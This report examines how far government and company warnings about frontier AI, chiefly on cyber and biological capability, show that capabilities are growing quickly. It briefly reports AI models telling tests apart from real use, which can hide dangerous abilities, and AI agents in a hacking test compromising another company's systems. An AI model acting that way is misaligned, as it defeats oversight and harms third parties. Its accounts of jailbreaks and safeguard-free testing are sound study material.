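# Official warnings about frontier AI: how far they can be trusted as a sign of rapid capability growth

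## Who issues warnings about AI and what they warn of

An official warning about AI is a public statement or act by a government body that expresses concern about what AI models can do or what people may use them for. Governments began to issue them in earnest in 2023, and by the autumn of 2026 they were issuing new ones every few weeks. Most are about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

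When a government body warns that AI is advancing dangerously fast, the warning often doesn't establish whether AI has in fact sped up. The officials behind it may have put the newest model through a difficult test and published the scores. They may have heard a worrying account from a company. Or they may have no new evidence and simply think the harm would be so grave that they should speak early. Before checking a warning more closely, readers can narrow down these possibilities by considering what information the body has access to and which of several quite different claims its officials are making.

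The meaning of "frontier" also changes over time. *Frontier AI*, a UK Government discussion paper of October 2023, defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". At the time that meant the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. In December 2026 it means systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so two warnings issued three years apart can use the same term for very different systems.

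### What each kind of body can see

Testing institutes have the closest view of the models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, runs experiments on new models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI describes its purpose as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its staff sometimes get a model before its public release, in a form that ordinary customers never see. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that they had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November 2026, with its cyber safeguards switched off.

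Safeguards are measures that stop a model from using or revealing an ability it has, such as trained refusals, filters and access limits. If a model with safeguards fails to break into a network, testers cannot easily tell whether it lacked the skill or refused the task. Turning the safeguards off lets them measure the skill itself, but the result no longer describes what a member of the public could get the model to do. To test hacking, AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish.

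These testers study models in a laboratory rather than how criminals use them, and they depend on developers for access. In April 2026, according to the news report *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'*, the UK relied on the American company Anthropic for access to its Claude Mythos Preview model and had no control over how the company built, trained or released it. The US counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) assigned CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations where appropriate. Some of its output therefore concerns China's position in AI rather than how fast the best models are improving.

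Security agencies monitor attackers. The main ones in this report are the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and, in the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NCSC described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors had brought it such incidents. This is good evidence about attackers but weaker evidence about the frontier, since the NCSC pointed to widely available attack software, cheap open models and illegal resellers of model access, all of which can spread even if the best models do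 not improve.

When security agencies describe the models themselves, they often repeat others' findings. New Zealand's NCSC, in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, relayed Anthropic's account that Mythos Preview could find zero-day vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker first uses it.

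By June 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury had raised an alarm over frontier AI, as Infosecurity Magazine noted. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the G20's financial regulators, had voiced similar concerns. Financial authorities know how banks and markets would cope with an attack, including which firms share the same software and how far a failure at one would spread. They do not generally test models, so they speak with most authority about consequences and rely on a testing institute or a developer for evidence of the capability itself.

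Some ministries can back their warnings with binding orders. The US Department of Commerce, for instance, can restrict technology exports. A binding order is riskier for a ministry than a press release, because companies lose business over it and may challenge it in court, so issuing one is some sign that officials mean what they say. But ministries also act for reasons of trade and rivalry, so even a serious order may not rest on a new finding about capability.

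Legislators usually have the least direct knowledge of the evidence. Members of a congressional or parliamentary committee may learn things in closed briefings that the public cannot, but their public statements about what they heard are secondhand and often come without a document or test result that anyone else can inspect.

Counting warnings is unwise for a similar reason. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) shows that the NCSC was responding to AISI's result, so the two government bodies' warnings rested on the same set of tests.

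### Five claims a warning may contain

Officials who warn about AI may be asserting any of the following, and many statements mix them.

- A level of capability, meaning what models can do now. AISI reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range without human help.
- A rate of growth, meaning how fast that level changes. AISI estimated in December 2025 that the length of some cyber tasks that models can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, a figure from the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.
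- Weak safeguards. AISI reported in the same month that every system it had tested remained open to some form of bypass.
- Spread to more users or to rival states. The NCSC judged in May 2025 that AI-enabled tools would "highly likely" put the means of intrusion within reach of more states and other groups.
- Expected harm. The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

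Only the claim about growth bears directly on whether AI progress has sped up, and "fast" growth can mean either a high rate or a rising one. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. As long as the doubling time stays at eight months, models are improving very quickly but no more quickly than before. Progress has sped up only if the doubling time gets shorter.

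Testers can get evidence of capability growth by giving successive models comparable tasks. AISI found that the success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. A striking score on a new test is much weaker evidence of how fast capabilities are growing, unless the testers also ran older models on it.

Models can become harder to jailbreak as they become more capable. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In 2023, crude methods could work. According to the UK Government's discussion paper, prompting a model to answer in the affirmative was often enough. AISI's staff look for universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safety rules in general. Between two generations of models, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, roughly 40-fold, while the models' abilities also rose.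 News that somebody has jailbroken a frontier model is therefore evidence about its safeguards, and the model may have had the ability that the jailbreak exposed for months.

AI capabilities would keep spreading for some time even if the leading companies stopped work tomorrow, because other developers copy existing capabilities and the price of using them falls. The harm also depends on factors such as how quickly organisations patch their software and whether criminals find the new tools worth the effort.

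The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement on 22 June 2026 that shows how easily these claims can be confused with one another. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the agency heads wrote that they expected frontier models to exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They were mainly forecasting when an effect would arrive. Readers would need to know what industry had expected to work out a rate of growth, and the signatories gave no figure.

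### The first warnings, 2023 and 2024

The UK government published its discussion paper in late October 2023, a week before it hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes the paper's two companions: a report on risks to 2025 that drew on intelligence assessments, and a set of scenarios to 2030 from the Government Office for Science.

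The paper stated fairly confidently that recent progress had been rapid and would probably continue for several years. Over a decade, the computing power that developers used to train AI systems had grown by a factor of 55 million. Better algorithms had roughly halved the computing power needed each year, and training data had grown by more than 50% a year. These figures measure companies' efforts more than the resulting gains in capability. As evidence of those gains, the paper cited published tests and examples. On calculus questions, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored below most humans, while GPT-4, released months later, scored around the human median.

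The paper drew its evidence from outside research and acknowledged the limits of that evidence. It described safety testing as ad hoc, with no established standards, and said that models might be more capable than tests had shown. It also reported that AI agents, systems that take long sequences of actions on their own, still struggled with most tasks. Researchers disagreed about future progress, according to the paper. In some surveys the median machine-learning researcher gave human-level machine intelligence a better than 10% chance by 2035, while many other researchers did not expect it within twenty years. A note at the front states that the paper is not government policy. The paper concluded that AI risk needed more research, a modest claim that its evidence could support.

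The companion report, the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew on intelligence that readers could not check. It predicted that by 2025 generative AI would more likely amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones.

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued the Bletchley Declaration, as James and Suleiman reported in *Britain publishes 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety* (2023). According to the UK Government's announcement, the signatories saw a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. This was a diplomatic text, and by writing "potential" the signatories did not commit to a probability or a date. The countries at the summit agreed the next day to support an international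 review of the science, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), so they issued their joint warning before they had jointly studied the evidence.

The NCSC was more specific in January 2024, when it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It takes such terms from a government yardstick that assigns each one a probability range, so the forecast can be checked.

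Two months later a much more alarming document appeared in the United States. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, wrote it under a $250,000 State Department contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The company's founders had been briefing the government since 2021. After some of those briefings, the department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, put out a tender in October 2022 for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it handles. ChatGPT came out the following month, so the bureau was not reacting to the surge of public attention that followed.

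*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a 247-page report, said in its executive summary that AI was developing so rapidly that events could overtake ordinary policymaking. It called for a licensing agency and for controls on the supply chain of advanced AI. It also warned that, in the worst case, the most advanced systems could "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species".

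The authors relied mostly on testimony. Over thirteen months, they spoke to more than two hundred people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and the leading AI companies. Of the fourteen references in the summary, eleven are statements by AI companies and their staff or press coverage of them, and only one is a technical research paper. The authors also privately asked experts at the companies for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%, as Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, and the authors called them informal and probably biased. No such incident happened, but even the highest estimate implied an 80% chance of that outcome, so it is weak evidence about whether the experts were wrong.

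Interviews of this kind can show that informed people are worried, but not how fast models are improving. The warning also came from a contractor, with funding from a government body, though headlines attached the State Department's name to it. Harris and colleagues stated on the first page that their views were not those of the department or the US government, and a department official told Egan the same.

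### Warnings by date

| Date | Body | Claim | Stated trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | UK Government | Frontier AI is improving rapidly and its risks need more research | The coming AI Safety Summit |
| 1 Nov 2023 | UK Government, 27 other countries and the EU | Frontier AI has the potential for catastrophic harm | The summit |
| Jan 2024 | NCSC | AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years | All-source intelligence assessment |
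| Mar 2024 | Gladstone AI, for the US State Department | Advanced AI could in the worst case threaten human extinction | A contract from 2022 |
| May 2025 | NCSC | AI-enabled intrusion tools will highly likely reach more states and groups | Follow-up to the January 2024 assessment |
| 18 Dec 2025 | AISI, via UK Government | The length of some cyber tasks models can do doubles about every eight months | Two years of AISI's own tests |
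| Apr 2026 | AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network | AISI's own test |
| 2026 | New Zealand's NCSC | Frontier models look set to change the cyber threat considerably | Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview |
| 22 June 2026 | Five Eyes cyber agencies, via NSA | Frontier AI will transform cyber attack and defence within months | None named |
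| 21 Sept 2026 | NCSC, via Martin | AI helps attackers more than defenders for now | A general argument about attack and defence |
| 3 Nov 2026 | NCSC, via Martin | The UK may see an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months | The surge in software flaws that vendors are finding |
| 24 Nov 2026 | NCSC, via Martin | AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September | Incident reports from organisations |
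| 1 Dec 2026 | AI Security Institute | Two OpenAI models can break into a hardened simulated network | AISI's own tests |
| 1 Dec 2026 | NCSC | AI's offensive cyber capability has taken a major step up | AISI's results of the same day |

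## Telling a precautionary warning from evidence

In September 2026 the NCSC warned, based on a general argument, that AI was helping attackers more than defenders. In December AISI warned about two OpenAI models after testing them on a simulated network. Both warnings may have been sensible, but AISI's should change a reader's beliefs about AI much more.

A precautionary warning is one officials issue because the possible harm is grave, even though the evidence for it is weak or incomplete. Officials can be right to issue one even when it provides almost no evidence of how fast AI is improving. Simple probability explains how both can be true.

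### How far a warning should shift a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

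The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the warning is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(warning if the claim is true) / P(warning if the claim is false)

If the ratio is 1, the officials would have warned just as readily either way, and the reader learns nothing.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI capability growth has sped up over the past year, and a cautious agency issues a warning. The reader guesses that the agency would have warned with probability 0.9 if growth had sped up and 0.6 if it had not. The second probability is high because the old rate of growth already worried the agency's staff. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the warning raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375, and the probability from 20% to about 27%.

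Suppose the warning depends on an independent test that compares new models with old ones. The reader guesses that officials would issue it with probability 0.8 if growth had sped up and 0.1 if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the warning raises the odds of a speed-up from 0.25 to 2, and the probability from 20% to about 67%.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real agency. The cautious agency was slightly more likely to warn of a real speed-up than the officials with the test were, but its warning is much weaker evidence because it would probably have warned anyway. A reader can judge a warning better by asking how likely the same officials were to give it in an ordinary year.

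The same rule applies to silence. If the cautious agency had issued no warning, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and the reader's 20% would have fallen to about 6%. Silence from a body that warns readily is more informative than a warning from it. The likelihood ratios of several warnings can be multiplied only if each warning adds separate evidence. If many bodies repeat one test result, their warnings add little to that result.

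A warning's ratio also depends on which claim a reader draws from it. A report that a model has broken into a well-defended network can have a high ratio for the claim that models can now do this, but a ratio close to 1 for the claim that capability growth has sped up.

### Why a cautious body should warn on thin evidence

Officials who are deciding whether to warn face a different calculation. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let C be the cost of warning, which includes the money that organisations spend in response and the alarm that the warning causes. Let B be the loss that the warning would avert if the danger is real. Officials who warn pay C for certain and save B with probability p, so their expected gain is pB − C. They should warn when this is positive, which means when

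p > C/B

Suppose a warning does 1 unit of harm (C) and prevents 50 units (B) if the danger is real. Officials should then warn whenever they put the probability of danger (p) above 2%, so even an official who is 97% sure there is no danger should speak up. A reader who knows C and B learns from the warning only that the official's p is above 2%, and it could be 3% or 90%.

Suppose an official should warn of a danger unless the chance that it is real is 2% or less, and starts out believing that the chance is 20%. To reach 2%, the odds have to fall from 1/4 to 1/49, a factor of about 12. That takes evidence about 12 times more probable if the danger is unreal than if it is real. With weaker evidence, or none, a warning is still the right choice, so it mainly shows that the official never received strong evidence against the danger.

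A warning can be justified and still be weak evidence that the danger is real. Whether officials should warn depends on how the downside of warning compares with the possible loss. How much a reader should learn from the warning depends on how much more often those officials warn when the danger is real than when it is not. A graver possible harm can make a warning easier to justify but weaker as evidence, because officials need less evidence before they can properly warn of it. Readers should therefore not take the severity of a warning as a sign of how much the officials know.

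### What the wording commits officials to

Officials could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing p, their probability estimate. Intelligence analysts have long struggled to express such estimates clearly. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, the American analyst Sherman Kent recalled an estimate about a possible attack by the Soviet bloc, and wrote that the analysts' duty was to decide how likely the attack was and then find language that would give the reader "our exact judgment".

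British analysts now use a fixed scale for this. Defence Intelligence developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s, and analysts across UK intelligence assessment use an updated form of it, according to the UK government. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current version, the Probability Yardstick:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
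| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use the words instead of exact percentages because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. They separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. This rating describes how sound and stable the basis for the judgement is, given the information behind it, the rigour of the analysis and how quickly the subject is changing. An analyst can therefore call an event "highly likely" with low confidence, meaning the estimate could change considerably when new information comes in.

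Readers can later score a forecast that uses a term from the yardstick, as long as it also names an observable event and a deadline. The NCSC's forecast that attackers would "highly likely" use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028 has all three. If no such attack happens by then, that single miss would not discredit the agency, because out of twenty forecasts at 80% to 90%, between two and four should fail. If ten failed, readers could conclude that the NCSC had been overconfident. The NCSC's judgement of January 2024, that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, is harder to score even though its probability is higher, because somebody would have to measure the volume and impact and then work out how much of the increase was due to AI.

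The same words may not stand for the same probabilities in other countries. The United States also has an official probability scale, but an analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments reported in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used it. Readers should not convert "likely" in an American statement into a percentage unless its authors say which scale they used.

Many warnings about AI contain no term from any probability scale, and "could" and "might" are the most common substitutes. The UK guidance tells analysts to avoid sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because they imply a judgement without making clear what it is. In a 2007 intelligence estimate on Iran, American analysts explained that they used "might" or "may" when they could not assess the likelihood at all, generally because information was missing or fragmentary (reproduced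 on the website Foreknowledge, 2012). "Could" commits an author to no more than that. Gladstone AI's 2024 report warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, threaten human extinction, and no event in any particular year can refute that claim.

The Iran estimate also defined "we cannot rule out", reserving the phrase for an unlikely or remote event whose consequences were serious enough to mention. AI companies use it to mean that their tests have failed to show that a model is safely below some threshold, without implying how likely it is that the model has crossed it. A reader who has learned the phrase from intelligence reports may take a company's warning too lightly. In either sense, the phrase can't be scored for accuracy because it remains true whether or not the event happens, and only a follow-up statement that settles the question can be right or wrong.

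"Anticipated" commits officials to a little more. In a June 2026 statement published by the NSA, the Five Eyes cyber agencies wrote that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations". The word suggests that they thought this more likely than not, but it is not on the British yardstick, even though the UK's NCSC was one of the agencies. According to the UK government, British intelligence analysts are expected to explain any probability wording they use from outside the yardstick. A public call to action need not meet that standard, and readers should not treat it as an intelligence assessment. CyberScoop reported that the agencies cited no secret or classified sources for their conclusion. It understood them to expect that advanced hacking capabilities would become broadly available to the public within the year. Readers could roughly check that prediction, because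 it has a deadline and describes a fairly observable event.

### Claude Opus 4: a precaution without an answer

Companies have used "cannot rule out" in publicly documented decisions, so readers can follow what happened next. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had, and said it did not know whether the model needed them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules from 2023, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. The threshold in this case concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use such weapons. The policy then requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include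 classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous information, and tighter security against theft of the model.

The policy applies the reasoning behind the C/B threshold. Anthropic said in its announcement that it must also use the higher standard when it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. The company could therefore activate ASL-3 without evidence that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, provided that it lacked good evidence that the model was safe.

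Anthropic did have some evidence of a real rise in capability. Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work. Some outside testers said Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic assessed at the same time, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold.

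Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 adds little to what the test results show about the model's abilities. After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to apply enhanced protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them, and to start improving them early. Anthropic would probably have activated ASL-3 whatever the tests showed, so the likelihood ratio of the activation was close to 1.

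Those results were hard to interpret. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, reviewed the biological tests of eight developers. It found that a low score on the public tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the tests leave out much of what makes the work difficult in practice, such as manual skill and access to a laboratory. Developers had also described many of their private tests too briefly for outsiders to judge. In one of Anthropic's, the threshold for significant additional risk was five times a baseline of 25%, or 125%, and the company had not published the scale that might explain this figure.

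Epoch AI concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It also concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. The two conclusions are consistent because the tests had not ruled out that risk and the harm would be enormous.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from a laboratory experiment. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use only the ordinary internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Claude Opus 4 series, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed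 the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result is only weak evidence against the fear behind ASL-3, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A result with no significant difference was therefore about 64% likely if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% likely if AI had no effect, given the usual 5% limit on false positives. The likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67, so someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally probable should have lowered their probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%.

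Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped modestly. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to complete more steps of each task. The trial did not cover the whole path to a weapon, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. They cautioned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

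By February 2026, Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biological tests that it could run quickly, Anthropic (2026) wrote, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not make a strong case that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. In July 2026, more than a year after the first activation, Anthropic still used precautionary wording in the system card for Claude Opus 5, writing that "we treat the model as having" the ability to help with known chemical and biological weapons.

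The ASL-3 decision therefore remains a reasonable precaution, and events have neither confirmed nor refuted the worry behind it. The decision is weak evidence that by May 2025 AI could already help amateurs build weapons, and the trial does little to show that the worry was unfounded.

### Astra: a precaution that proved right

OpenAI's warning about its Astra model was answered in 25 days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of testing and on the advice of experts.

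The Critical level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if it can find zero-day vulnerabilities of all severity levels and build working attacks on them, in many well-defended real-world critical systems, without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a complete and novel attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

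The warning of 7 August was more informative than routine caution, because OpenAI had not said the same of every new model. It had assessed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for the same abilities and placed it one level lower, at "High". The phrase "cannot rule out" gives readers some information only when a developer does not use it for every model.

OpenAI acted before it had proof. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which appeared on 18 August, reports that the company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Astra was only part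 of the reason for these measures. OpenAI was also responding to an incident, not involving Astra, in which AI agents running one of its hacking tests had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, which it had until then only suspected. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities in the process. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and took full control of a well-defended operating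 system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, the first it had placed at the Critical level, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI was grading its own model, and the grade involved some judgement. The framework refers to "many" well-defended systems, while the expert trials OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. However, the demonstrations were specific, and AISI later got a similar result from its own test. Astra did have the level of capability that the precaution of 7 August was meant for.

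OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 20 flaws and showed that its newer model was much better. Results from two models are enough to estimate a rate of improvement, but testers need results from at least three, with dates, to show that the rate has risen.

The Astra question was quicker to settle than the one about Claude Opus 4, largely because it concerned hacking rather than biology. Testers can run a hacking test in days, and a successful break-in is obvious. Finding out whether AI helps novices in a laboratory takes months of human work, and even then the result may be unclear. If a warning about biology stays unresolved for a year, that may only reflect how slow the research is, so the delay should not count against the warning.

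### The case for acting before proof, and its cost to trust

Governments face the same choice, usually with less access to the models. The *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, calls their problem the "evidence dilemma". Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, observes that AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm.

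Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Some mistakes are permanent, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. According to the report, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

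These are good reasons to act before proof when the burden is small or the action is easy to undo. Both were true of Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic later judged that the cost of applying them was reasonable, and it had kept the option of removing them if Claude Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. OpenAI's precautions were a greater burden, but it could lift the pauses one by one as its security improved. The case is weaker for a law or licensing system that would be hard to repeal, since a mistaken warning would then do much more harm. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, and the dilemma it describes does not by itself favour acting early.

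The main objection to precautionary warnings is that nobody can show them to be wrong. An agency that says it "cannot rule out" a catastrophe is right whether or not the catastrophe comes. Its officials therefore risk little by warning again, and the public has no way to tell a careful agency from a careless one. People who have heard many such warnings without seeing any harm may stop listening, even when a warning matters.

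The C/B calculation can include this loss of trust. Suppose a warning averts only a fraction e of the loss because many people ignore it. Officials should then warn only when p exceeds C/(eB). With C at 1 and B at 50, the threshold is 2% if everyone responds, but it rises to 8% if distrust reduces e to a quarter. Frequent early warnings can therefore make later early warnings useless, because a distrusted agency needs stronger evidence to justify a warning.

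Anthropic's experience suggests that the problem is real. The company had hoped that when a model reached one of its thresholds, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it was often unsure whether a model had done so. It took precautions for its own models, but admitted that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by others. Epoch AI noted that outsiders could do little more than take the companies' word about the biological tests.

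The objection is strongest against warnings that officials issue and never follow up. OpenAI's warning about Astra was also impossible to refute on the day it appeared, but the company had published a definition of the Critical level and reported test results less than four weeks later. Government bodies could do the same by stating what evidence would lead them to withdraw a warning and when they will report back.

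## Finding what triggered a warning: the Claude Mythos Preview alarm of April 2026

Officials seldom set out all the evidence behind a warning, so readers often have to infer it from dates, links and the tests that officials mention. The alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good case to practise on. Within six weeks of the model's announcement, ministers, central bankers and regulators in the United States, Canada and the UK had responded to it, and most left some record of what prompted them.

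A warning's trigger explains why officials spoke when they did, but the reason to believe them may lie in other evidence. Anthropic's announcement prompted almost all the warnings of that spring, but one government body, AISI, also tested the model and published the results.

### Anthropic's announcement

On Tuesday 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before other developers had similar models. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

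The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

Anthropic's researchers were more guarded in the technical account they published the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They explained that the model had rated the severity of most of the flaws. Human contractors had reviewed 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of them. The figure of "thousands" depends on the unreviewed reports being about as good.

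Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so the researchers could not safely describe them, and they admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of several unreleased reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document later that gives the same code. The researchers promised to release each report within 135 days of telling the software's makers about the flaw.

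Anthropic's best evidence of a jump in capability came from testing two models on the same task. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. When the researchers had it try to turn those flaws into exploits (working attacks), it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic designed, ran and graded the test, so on 7 April readers had only the company's own account of the result.

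### The meeting at the US Treasury

That same Tuesday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks, including Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, to an urgent meeting. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry meeting.

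The public learned of this warning later that week from unnamed sources. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, then confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). No transcript or document has shown what Bessent and Powell told the banks.

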